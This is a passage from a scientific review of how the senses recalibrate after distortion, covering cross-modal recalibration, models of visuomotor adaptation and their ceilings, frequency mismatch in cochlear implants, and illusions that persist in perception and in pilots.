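Hearing can also change to agree with vision. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because people hear a sound as closer to a matching sight than it really is. If an experimenter repeatedly presents a sound and a light a fixed distance apart, people later hear the sound alone as shifted towards where the light was.

Touch can have a similar effect. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible artificial hand and the person's own hidden hand at the same time. Many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, and the felt position of their real hand drifts towards it.

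Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026), in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, review such experiments and conclude that recalibration is usually strongest when the gap between the senses is small or moderate, and levels off or declines when the gap is larger. The rubber hand illusion also weakens as the rubber hand gets farther from the real one. This is probably because a large gap suggests that the signals come from two separate sources, in which case neither sense need be wrong.

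The standard model of this judgement uses Bayes' rule:

P(one source) = L₁·p / (L₁·p + L₂·(1 − p))

Here p is how likely a single source seemed beforehand. L₁ is the probability of the observed gap if there is one source, and L₂ is its probability if there are two.

Suppose p is 0.5. If a 5° gap occurs 8% of the time with one source and 2% of the time with two, a gap of that size has an 80% chance of coming from a single source. If a 20° gap occurs 0.1% of the time with one source and 2% of the time with two, the chance of a single source is about 5%. A listener who adjusts in proportion to both the gap and the chance of a single source would respond as if the gap were 5 × 0.8 = 4° in the first case and about 20 × 0.05 = 1° in the second.

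Liu and colleagues caution that no one has yet shown that this judgement controls recalibration. They suggest an experiment that keeps the gap fixed while varying how strongly people believe the signals share a source. If recalibration depends only on the size of the gap, changing the belief should not affect it.

Recalibration also depends on whether anything reveals the true value. People judge the direction of their own movement partly by sight and partly by the balance organs of the inner ear. When experimenters make the two conflict and tell people whether their answers are right, the estimates from both senses shift together to reduce the error. Without this feedback, the two estimates move towards each other. As in a sensor network without an anchor, this makes the senses agree but doesn't ensure they are right.

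The accurate sense may even adjust to the distorted one. When researchers shifted the vision of young barn owls, the map of sound locations in the birds' brains moved to match, although their hearing was accurate. The effect was much weaker in adult owls.

### Does the error seem to be one's own?

People who miss a target because their muscles are tired should adjust their movements, but if a gust of wind caused the miss, adjusting would probably make the next attempt worse. *Sensorimotor Recalibration Depends on Attribution of Sensory Prediction Errors to Internal Causes* (Wilke, Synofzik and Lindner, 2013) tested whether adaptation depends on what people think caused the error.

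Eleven people pointed in directions of their own choice while a marker showed the position of their hidden fingertip. On each of these trials, the computer rotated the marker's position by a random angle of 0 to 40° in either direction, and participants knew it would. After each movement, they indicated where they thought they had pointed. If the marker was 10° off and a person's estimate moved 5.7° towards it, the researchers concluded that the person had attributed 57% of the error to their own movement. Participants then pointed without a marker and gave another estimate, which measured how much of the error carried over.

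| Rotation | Share attributed to own movement | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 54% | no significant effect |
| 10° | 57% | 20% |
| 20° | 38% | 14% |
| 40° | 19% | 7% |

The carry-over was about 2.0° after a 10° rotation and 2.8° after a rotation of either 20° or 40°. At each of the three rotations, more of the error carried over when people had attributed more of it to themselves. This suggests that the share carried over depends on what people take the cause to be, and not only on the size of the error.

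Nobody asked the participants what had caused the errors, so this is an indirect measure of attribution. Both measures are also judgements about where the finger went, and one might have influenced the next. Wilke and colleagues looked for such an influence after trials without rotation and found no significant correlation.

A more direct test is to change what people believe. Wang, Lam and colleagues did this in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* (October 2026). The rotation grew by half a degree per movement up to 70°, then shrank to 25°. They described this schedule in detail to one group, and told the other only that people's movements tend to become biased with repetition, especially when they can't see their hand.

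Both groups corrected equally well for the rotation. At three points the researchers removed the cursor and told everyone to reach straight for the target. In an earlier group that received neither explanation, reaches on these tests were still off by 10 to 14°. This aftereffect was 6.4° smaller in the group that knew about the rotation, and 9.2° larger in the group that expected its own movements to become biased. The explanations may not account for the whole difference, because only the group that knew about the rotation had first practised with sudden 70° rotations.

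Wang and colleagues also showed the cursor 1.5 seconds late, a delay that almost eliminates the usual unconscious recalibration. They therefore conclude that the aftereffect came from a separate process, which they call "implicit aiming", in which people choose a different direction without realising it. Their result is good evidence that beliefs about the cause of an error affect implicit aiming, but it doesn't show that the usual recalibration depends on those beliefs.

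### A model of learning and forgetting

Researchers commonly describe adaptation with a simple equation. Let x(t) be the person's correction on movement t, in degrees, and let r be the rotation. Then

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·(r − x(t))

The error on each movement is r − x(t). The person learns a fraction b of that error and keeps a fraction a of the earlier correction, forgetting the rest.

With a = 0.95, b = 0.2 and a 30° rotation, the first movement has no correction and misses by 30°. The next has a correction of 0.2 × 30 = 6°. The one after that has 0.95 × 6 + 0.2 × 24 = 10.5°, and the next about 13.9°. To find where the correction stops growing, set x(t+1) equal to x(t) and solve:

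final correction = b·r / (1 − a + b) = 6 / 0.25 = 24°

At 24°, the person forgets 5% of the correction, or 1.2°, between one movement and the next. The remaining error is 6°, and learning 20% of it adds 1.2° back, so further practice brings no improvement. If the person retained 99% of the correction between movements (a = 0.99), it would reach 28.6°, and with no forgetting it would eventually reach the full 30°.

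The model also produces an aftereffect. If the experimenter removes the rotation once the correction has reached 24°, the next reach misses by about 24° in the opposite direction. If the experimenter then hides the cursor, so the person sees no errors, the correction fades by 5% per movement and halves in about 14 movements.

The remaining error is always the same share of the rotation, here 20%. A person with these values would correct 48° of a 60° rotation. Researchers can therefore test the model by changing the size of the rotation.

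### Does knowing about the distortion help?

In *An implicit plan overrides an explicit strategy during visuomotor adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) told people that the cursor would move 45° anticlockwise from where they aimed, so they should aim at the neighbouring target, 45° clockwise from the one they wanted to hit. At first this strategy cancelled the rotation completely. But as people continued, they made increasingly large errors, according to *Contributions of implicit and explicit memories to sensorimotor adaptation of movement extent*.

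The unconscious system was apparently responding to the 45° difference between where the person aimed and where the cursor went, even though the cursor was landing on the right target. If unconscious adaptation added 10° to the deliberate correction of 45°, the hand would move 55° clockwise and the cursor would land 10° beyond the target. *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* notes that people's movements changed by the same amount in this group as in a control group that used no strategy, where the change improved performance.

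*Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* concludes that unconscious learning can override a person's strategy under some conditions, but that people can also deliberately change their strategy to get back on target.

Fixed-feedback experiments remove the need for a strategy. The cursor travels at the same angle from the target, such as 15° to the left, wherever the hand goes. In *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, the experimenters explained this to the participants and told them to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. In such experiments, the hand still drifts away from the target in the direction opposite to the cursor. People do not notice the drift, as *Motor biases reflect a misalignment between visual and proprioceptive reference frames* (2026) points out.

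In their 2022 review, Tsay and colleagues put the average upper limit of this drift at 15 to 25° and found that the limit stays about the same over a wide range of cursor angles. In one experiment with angles from 0 to 45°, the initial speed of adaptation increased with the angle only up to about 6°.

These people knew the cursor's error was not their own, but their hands drifted anyway. If recalibration depends on attributing an error to oneself, as Wilke and colleagues argue, the attribution must be at least partly unconscious. Distraction doesn't prevent the drift either. In *Automatic, But Not Autonomous* (2026), people who had to monitor a second visual display while reaching adapted more than people who only reached.

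Knowledge does help when people can use it to choose where to aim. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a review of this research, reports that deliberate correction grows with the size of the rotation, while unconscious correction stays much the same. After people adapt to a 45° rotation, the average aftereffect is only about 15 to 25°, so much of the correction must have been deliberate. When the screen shows a mirror image of the movement, deliberate correction accounts for over 90% of learning.

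Deliberate correction also has drawbacks. People take longer to start moving when the rotation is larger, and older adults are worse at finding a strategy, although they adapt unconsciously at least as well as younger adults. But strategies still work when feedback arrives late, and people usually find them faster the second time they meet the same rotation.

### Why does unconscious adaptation stop?

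Forgetting alone does not easily explain the ceiling. With fixed feedback, the error e never shrinks, so the learning model becomes x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·e and settles at b·e/(1 − a). With a = 0.95 and a learning rate of b = 0.2, a cursor fixed at 15° would eventually push the hand 60° off target. Lowering the learning rate to about 0.067 would give a more realistic 20°, but it would also give 60° for a cursor fixed at 45°. In experiments, both angles lead to about the same ceiling.

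Some researchers keep the model by assuming that people learn a smaller share of an error when it is large, because large errors are rare and more likely to have an outside cause. If tripling the error, e, cuts that share, b, to a third, then b·e stays the same and so does the ceiling. This assumption fits Wilke and colleagues' finding that people attribute less of a large error to themselves.

Another explanation is that the motor system can change only by a limited amount in a short time. Longer practice doesn't seem to remove the limit. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, trained people for five consecutive days, and the unconscious part of their adaptation still levelled off.

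Conscious strategy may also take away the error that unconscious adaptation needs. Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, assume that both respond to the distance between cursor and target. The final unconscious correction is then

b / (1 − a + b) × (r − deliberate correction)

With the same values as before, the first factor is 0.8, so unconscious correction for a 30° rotation reaches 24° when people use no strategy. If they deliberately correct by 20°, only 10° is left, and unconscious correction reaches 0.8 × 10 = 8°, although their capacity for unconscious learning hasn't changed.

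Albert and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment with sudden rotations of 20°, 40° and 60°. Unconscious correction was about 10° in all three groups, but people's strategies had grown almost as fast as the rotation, leaving about the same amount of error to learn from. The researchers then had 37 people adapt to a rotation that rose from 15° to 60° in four steps. Strategies grew by about 0.56° for each extra degree of rotation, compared with 0.95° in the earlier experiment, and unconscious correction increased with the rotation. The earlier 10° was therefore not a hard limit.

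The model also fitted data from a third experiment, in which unconscious correction rose between rotations of 15° and 30°, stayed level at 60° and fell at 90°. When the rotation increased by 30°, from 60° to 90°, people's strategic correction increased by 53°, so less error remained for unconscious learning.

In all these experiments, the researchers calculated strategy by subtracting unconscious correction from the total, so the two measures were bound to be related. Albert and colleagues repeated the analysis using total correction instead and got nearly identical predictions.

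Competition cannot explain the unconscious correction in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment. The strategy initially put the cursor on the target, so this equation predicts no such correction. Albert and colleagues accept that people also learn from the difference between where they aim and where the cursor goes, especially when the screen shows other landmarks to aim at. Competition also doesn't explain the ceiling in fixed-feedback experiments, because people there reach straight for the target and don't need a strategy.

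Tsay and colleagues proposed in a 2022 review that people adapt until their hand feels as if it is on the target. Vision first pulls the hand's felt position about 5° towards the cursor. The hand then feels off target, and unconscious adaptation moves the hand the other way to correct this.

This theory also explains how a felt shift of 5° could lead to a much larger correction. The brain estimates the hand's position by combining sensation from the arm with the position it expects from the movement command, which is the target. It gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Adaptation then stops at

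felt shift × (1 + variance of sensation / variance of expectation)

If sensation has three times the variance of expectation, it gets a quarter of the weight in the combined estimate. The hand must then move 20° to change that estimate by the 5° needed to cancel the felt shift. Variance ratios from 2 to 4 give ceilings on adaptation from 15 to 25°. The ceiling does not depend on the size of the visual error because the felt shift levels off at about 5°.

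The theory also fits Ruttle and colleagues' results. They found that the shift in felt position was almost complete after the first block while the aftereffect kept growing, and suggested that separate processes might be responsible. But a quick change in felt position could also drive a slower change in movement.

Other evidence comes from differences between people. Those whose felt hand position shifts more tend to adapt more, as do those whose sense of position is less precise. In one experiment, a robot moved each participant's arm while a cursor travelled to where a target had been. The robot gradually turned the arm's path away from the cursor's, and participants' felt hand position shifted by about 5°. When they later reached for the target on their own, they missed in the opposite direction, and those with larger felt shifts missed by more.

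Tsay and colleagues acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational. People who have lost the sense of position in their limbs also adapt to rotated cursors much as others do, which is a serious difficulty for a theory based on that sense. In a 2025 paper, *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, people controlled a cursor by pushing on a fixed handle, so their hands gave them little information about whether they had reached the target. The results suggest that predictions based on the movement command also contribute to adaptation. A stronger test would change the felt shift directly and measure whether the ceiling changed with it.

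### Does more time to prepare remove the remaining error?

Even when people combine deliberate and unconscious correction, they often stop a few degrees short. Langsdorf and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people start moving too soon. Aiming away from a target requires mentally rotating the intended direction, which takes longer for larger angles. In their experiment, people corrected fully for a 45° rotation when they had to wait 2.5 seconds before moving.

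*Residual errors in visuomotor adaptation persist despite extended motor preparation periods* (Weightman, Brittain and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea online with three waiting times and three rotations. Each of the nine groups had 20 people, and each person made 280 reaches with the rotated cursor. The table shows the share of the rotation that people corrected in the last 40 reaches.

| Rotation | 0.35 seconds to prepare | 1 second | 2.5 seconds |
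|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 84.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| 45° | 67.3% | 85.1% | 86.1% |
| 60° | 62.4% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

People with only 0.35 seconds to prepare corrected much less for the two larger rotations than people with more time, as one would expect if they had to move before finishing the mental rotation. But every group fell significantly short of a full correction. For the 30° rotation, more time made no significant difference, so unfinished planning cannot explain the remaining error at that angle.

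With 2.5 seconds to prepare, people corrected between 82 and 86% of each of the three rotations. The learning-and-forgetting model predicts a constant share, but this result supports the model only weakly because the totals include deliberate corrections.

The groups with the least time also had the largest aftereffects. This could be because the two kinds of learning compete, so that when people have no time to use a strategy, unconscious adaptation has more error to correct.

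Weightman and colleagues couldn't fully explain why their results differed from Langsdorf's. Testing people at home was probably not the reason, because another 20 people who did the 45° task in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to prepare, corrected 87.2% of the rotation. Other differences between the studies could still explain the gap. Langsdorf's participants moved a stylus on a tablet and waited for a tone, while Weightman's used a mouse or trackpad and followed a visual countdown that might have distracted them. Weightman's participants could also see their hands.

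People can correct past the point where adaptation usually stops. Weightman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which, after people had adapted, the computer began showing the same small error however they moved. They then tried other directions, and some of their corrections went beyond the full rotation.

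## How long can a perceptual miscalibration last?

Most experiments on adapted reaching last an hour or two, and even the longer ones last only a few days. A cochlear implant, by contrast, can distort hearing for as long as someone wears it. Surgeons place the device in a deaf ear, where it stimulates the auditory nerve directly. It often sends sounds to nerve cells tuned to higher frequencies than the sounds themselves. The distortion stays nearly constant, and doctors can estimate it from a scan. Many people wear the implant for more than ten hours a day, so lack of time should not keep them from adapting.

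### Why an implant shifts sounds upwards

The cochlea is a coiled tube in the inner ear, and each place along it responds best to a particular frequency. High frequencies belong near the entrance and low ones near the far end. A standard formula, the Greenwood function, gives the frequency in hertz at each place:

frequency = 165.4 × (10^(2.1x) − 0.88)

Here x is the distance from the far end as a fraction of the tube's length. The formula gives about 20 Hz at the far end, 1,710 Hz halfway along and 20,700 Hz at the entrance. In a cochlea 34 mm long, moving 4.6 mm from the midpoint towards the entrance doubles the frequency, a shift of one octave.

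A cochlear implant's processor divides sound into frequency bands and sends each band to one contact on an electrode array, a thin strip that the surgeon threads into the cochlea from its entrance. A short array doesn't reach the cells tuned to low frequencies, but the processor sends low frequencies to the array's deepest contact because the listener would otherwise miss them in speech. If that contact sits beside cells tuned to 700 Hz and receives sounds near 250 Hz, those sounds stimulate cells tuned about one and a half octaves too high.

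This shift keeps the frequencies in order, so a listener could in principle relearn what each one means. Implants also lose detail by reducing sound to a small number of channels, and relearning can't restore that detail.

### Three years with a voice that is too high

People with a cochlear implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other can compare what they hear through each. *Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist* (Dorman, Natale and colleagues, 2022) reports on five women in this position, whose electrode arrays were 18.5 mm long. Scans showed that speech was reaching cells tuned one to two octaves too high.

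The researchers played a man's voice to each woman's implant, then played it to her normal ear and altered it until she said the two sounded alike. They could raise the pitch of the voice or shift its formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that make a speaker sound large or small. Raising the formants by 125 Hz is enough to make a voice sound like one of the Munchkins in *The Wizard of Oz*. The table shows the shifts each woman needed in two tests.

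| Participant | Months of implant use | Formant shift (Hz) | Pitch shift (Hz) | Similarity of match (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7, then 39 | 150, then 100 | 80, then 80 | 9.2, then 9.8 |
| 2 | 3, then 17 | 100, then 140 | 10, then 10 | 9.8, then 9.9 |
| 3 | 6, then 30 | 320, then 320 | 10, then 10 | 9.7, then 9.0 |
| 4 | 10, then 41 | 0, then 500 | 0, then 50 | 7, then 8 |
| 5 | 20, then 47 | 80, then 0 | 30, then 30 | 8, then 9 |

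The first three women gave the closest matches, and their average formant shift fell just slightly, from 190 Hz to 187 Hz. Only the fifth woman's formants returned to normal, but the voice still sounded 30 Hz too high to her.

Electrode position probably explains much of this. In earlier work by the same laboratory, people with 28 mm arrays needed no upward shift in formants with their usual settings, but needed higher formants, a higher pitch or both after the researchers switched off the deepest contacts.

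The study had only five participants, and it could have missed early adaptation because none of them made a match on the day their implant was switched on. Four of the women remembered the voice as "chipmunk-like" at first, so it may have sounded even higher then.

Tóth, Németh and colleagues (2023), in *Matching the pitch perception of the cochlear implanted ear*, found similar shifts using single tones. Their 12 participants had used an implant alongside a normal ear for one to five years. The deepest contact, which receives sounds near 250 Hz, sounded like tones of 455 to 807 Hz, or about 1.25 octaves too high on average. The gap at the middle contact was only about 0.4 octaves. The researchers had chosen people who disliked the sound of their implants, so other users may adapt better. Dorman and colleagues cite studies in which the pitch of a contact fell with experience, and others in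 which it did not.

These listeners could compare the implant with their normal ear all day, yet large shifts remained. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the brain treats the implant's signal with "benign neglect". That seems plausible, since the normal ear can handle most conversation and a voice that sounds too high causes no obvious failure, whereas someone wearing prisms keeps missing the target.

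### Speech can make sense while it still sounds wrong

By the second test, four of Dorman's five participants described the sound of their implant as "normal". The first woman also called it clear, crisp and rich. Yet the researchers had to raise the voice's pitch by 80 Hz, flatten its intonation to a quarter of the usual range, blur it heavily and add a metallic ring to match what she heard. Dorman and colleagues think "normal" may have come to mean "familiar". A questionnaire alone would have suggested that these women had adapted.

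They also understood speech fairly well. At the first test they averaged 73% on sentences in quiet, compared with 63% for a large sample of implant users. At the second test they averaged 63%, so their understanding had not improved with time either.

In *Longitudinal Correlation of Frequency-to-Place Mismatch and Postoperative Speech Perception Outcomes*, Sahara, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) looked at how the effect of mismatch on understanding speech changes over the first year. They studied 35 Japanese adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak and had received the same 28 mm array. They used scans to estimate each person's mismatch at a contact in the 1 to 2 kHz region, which matters most for speech. The table shows how strongly this mismatch correlated with scores on four tests, after allowing for age and hearing before surgery. A negative number means people with a larger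 mismatch tended to score worse.

| Test | 3 months (35 people) | 6 months (33 people) | 12 months (27 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonants | −0.52 | −0.41 | −0.50 |
| Single syllables | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| Words | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Sentences | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.13 |

The link faded for words and sentences but hardly at all for consonants and syllables. People may have become better at using context to guess what they heard, without hearing the individual sounds much more accurately.

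Only the result for consonants at three months remained significant after correction for the number of tests. It is also uncertain whether the correlation weakened over time, because with 27 people, the correlation for sentences at 12 months could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, a range that includes the value at three months. Mismatch was smaller in people with deeper arrays, which may help for other reasons, such as stimulating more distinct groups of cells.

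Some evidence suggests that the effect is temporary. Tóth and colleagues cite a study in which mismatch affected speech perception in noise at first, but generally not after a year. But *Influence of Electric Frequency-to-Place Mismatches on the Early Speech Recognition Outcomes* (Dillon, Canfarotta and colleagues, 2023) found no sign of recovery in the first six months. Its 21 participants still had some natural low-frequency hearing in the implanted ear, which the device amplified. The researchers randomly assigned 15 to the standard frequency map and six to a map matched to their electrode positions.

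Across all 21 people, each semitone of mismatch (a twelfth of an octave) was associated with a word score roughly 3 points lower. Among the 15 with standard maps, the gap between people with small and large mismatches widened over the six months. Dillon and colleagues had considered that the remaining natural hearing might make new speech sounds easier to learn, or might slow adaptation by keeping the brain anchored to the original frequencies. The results fit the second idea better, though the study did not test it directly.

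### Is a corrected map better than waiting?

An audiologist can reduce the mismatch without surgery by using software to change which frequencies go to which contact. Lambriks, van Hoof and colleagues tested this in 14 new users (*Imaging-based frequency mapping for cochlear implants*, 2023). With the standard map, the median mismatch was 1.5 octaves. The researchers used scans to make each person a second map that was closer to the cochlea's natural arrangement.

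Whichever map people learn first has an advantage, so it is hard to compare two maps worn one after the other. Lambriks and colleagues therefore gave each participant two processors with different maps and a random schedule for which to wear each day. Participants did not know which processor held which map. They followed the schedule for three months, then chose freely between the processors for another three.

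After the first three months, the median score for words was higher with the standard map (68%) than with the scan-based one (47%), as was the score for sentences in quiet (89% versus 79%). Of these differences, only the one for sentences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Twelve people chose to keep the standard map. The other two preferred the scan-based map and understood speech better with it, and none of the factors the researchers examined explained why.

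The mismatch may still have been harmful, because the new map also had drawbacks. The deepest contact typically lay beside cells tuned to about 850 Hz, so a strictly matched map would have discarded all the speech below that frequency. *Effects of tonotopic matching and spatial cues on segregation of competing speech* describes the same problem with a contact at 500 Hz.

Lambriks and colleagues compromised by putting the low frequencies into fewer, wider channels. They also stimulated the deepest contacts to imitate an extra one further in, which some people heard as an echo. The scan-based map reduced the shift, but it used three fewer contacts on average than the standard map, so people got less low-frequency detail.

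Another trial, *Comparison of tonotopic and default frequency fitting for speech understanding in noise* (Creff, Lambert and colleagues), had the opposite result. New users again tried both kinds of map in random order, and neither they nor the testers knew which was which. The matched map significantly improved speech recognition in noise, according to *Refined anatomy-based fitting reduces interaural place mismatch and improves speech outcomes* (Kurz, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). That paper's review of other studies finds mixed results overall and suggests that the benefit depends on how deeply the electrode array is inserted and how large the initial mismatch was.

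New cochlear implant users can learn one frequency map without forgetting another. In *Learning to hear again with alternating cochlear frequency allocations* (Van Hoof, Lambriks and colleagues, 2025), people who switched maps daily learned to understand speech with both. After choosing one, they continued to improve with it and, on average, performed as well as before with the other.

### Correcting the map after years of use

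Someone who has adapted to a wrong map might do worse with a right one, just as a model trained on a faulty thermometer's readings might do worse after a technician repairs the thermometer. This happened in a study that Lambriks and colleagues describe. Experienced users tried a map based on the Greenwood function for at least six weeks and understood speech less well with it than with their usual map.

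Tóth and colleagues had better results. They asked their 12 dissatisfied users to match the pitch of five contacts to tones in the normal ear, fitted a smooth curve through the matches and used it to reassign all the frequencies. The matching took 20 to 30 minutes. Nearly all participants noticed an improvement at once, and some stopped hearing two different voices when one person spoke. After two weeks, their average score for words in noise had risen from 61% to 71%.

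The study had no control group, and everyone knew what the new map was meant to do, so some of the gain could have come from expectation or practice with the test. Two people who had been deaf for 20 and 49 years before surgery gained only 5 points each and noticed almost no change in sound quality. A 70-year-old man gained nothing on the test but said the sound was more natural.

In *Anatomy-based fitting improves speech perception in noise for cochlear implant recipients*, Kurz, Herrmann and colleagues (2024) also found that a scan-based map helped experienced users. The 12 participants each had one normal ear and had used their implants for nearly three years on average. After four weeks with the new map, they could follow sentences in noise that was 1.1 to 1.7 decibels louder than before, depending on where the noise came from. Their scores in quiet with the implant alone stayed at about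 72%. All 12 kept the new map, but they always tried it second, so practice may again explain part of the gain.

Electrode depth may explain some of the difference from Lambriks's trial. In the 2024 study, the deepest contacts lay beside cells tuned to between 39 and 435 Hz, so matching the map usually removed little or no low-frequency speech. The normal ear also supplied whatever the implant left out. A corrected map could help people with one normal ear by making the two ears match, even if it did nothing for the implanted ear alone.

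The brain locates sounds by comparing signals from the two ears, so those signals need to match. Kurz and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that this comparison adapts less than pitch does. In a 2021 study, Bernstein and colleagues found that the pairs of contacts that worked best together for locating sounds agreed with the positions on scans, but the pairs that sounded equal in pitch did not. Experience had apparently changed the pitch of some contacts without changing the circuits that compare the ears. Waiting longer may therefore do little to correct this kind of mismatch.

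Kurz and colleagues then tried to align the two ears of nine people who had an implant in each, with electrode arrays that reached different depths. They kept the preferred ear's frequency map and changed the other ear's map to match it. The average misalignment between the ears fell from 34° to 6° around the cochlea's spiral, and word scores with both ears rose from 78% to 83%. But the preferred ear also improved with its map unchanged, so the study can't separate the effect of the new map from practice. One of the researchers worked for the implant's manufacturer.

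Experienced users often resist a sudden change of frequencies, and Kurz and colleagues recommend adjusting gradually based on what the person hears. The scan-based target may also be inaccurate, because recent work they cite suggests that the usual formulas overestimate the mismatch at conversational loudness. A map that follows the formula exactly could then correct too much.

### Illusions that survive measurement

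Implant users rarely know how far their hearing is shifted, but people can know the exact size of a visual illusion and still see it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but the one with inward-pointing arrowheads at its ends looks longer than the one with outward-pointing arrowheads. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them with a ruler and knows they are equal.

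Practice can reduce the error more than knowing about the illusion does. In experiments going back to the early 1900s, people who judged the figure many times made smaller errors, often without anyone telling them the right answer. This shows that their responses changed, but it is weaker evidence that the lines came to look different, because a person adjusting one line to match the other can learn to stop a little short of where they seem equal.

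As with prisms, an aftereffect would help distinguish the two. If practice had changed perception, plain lines in the same positions might briefly look unequal in the opposite direction.

### Why pilots learn to trust instruments

A known illusion can be fatal for pilots. The organs in the inner ear that sense tilt respond to the combined force of gravity and acceleration. When an aircraft in level flight speeds up at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, the combined force on the pilot leans backwards by arctan(0.2), or about 11°, as it would if the aircraft were flying steadily with its nose 11° up. The acceleration increases the pilot's apparent weight by only 2%, which is hard to notice. In cloud or darkness, the pilot may feel a steep climb and push the nose down towards the ground.

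Turning causes a related error. The inner ear's rotation sensors respond to changes in rotation, so their signal fades during a long, steady turn. If the turn is balanced, the combined force of gravity and the turn also points straight down through the seat. The pilot can then feel level while the aircraft is banked, and can feel banked the other way after returning to level flight, a false tilt that pilots call "the leans".

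Practice can't resolve these ambiguities, so pilots need other information, usually from the view outside or the attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's angle to the horizon. Instructors often create the illusions in rotating chairs or simulators so that trainees learn to recognise them and follow the instruments anyway.

Experienced pilots still report the leans, so training doesn't make everyone immune. But these reports don't show whether the false sense of tilt weakens with experience. Researchers could test this by putting pilots and non-pilots in a dark centrifuge, asking them how far they feel tilted, and separately recording how they move the controls. If training changes only how pilots respond to the sensation, both groups should report the same tilt, but the pilots should make fewer wrong corrections.

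A pilot who follows an instrument also depends on its accuracy. A failed attitude indicator can show a convincing but false bank, so many aircraft carry a second one for comparison.
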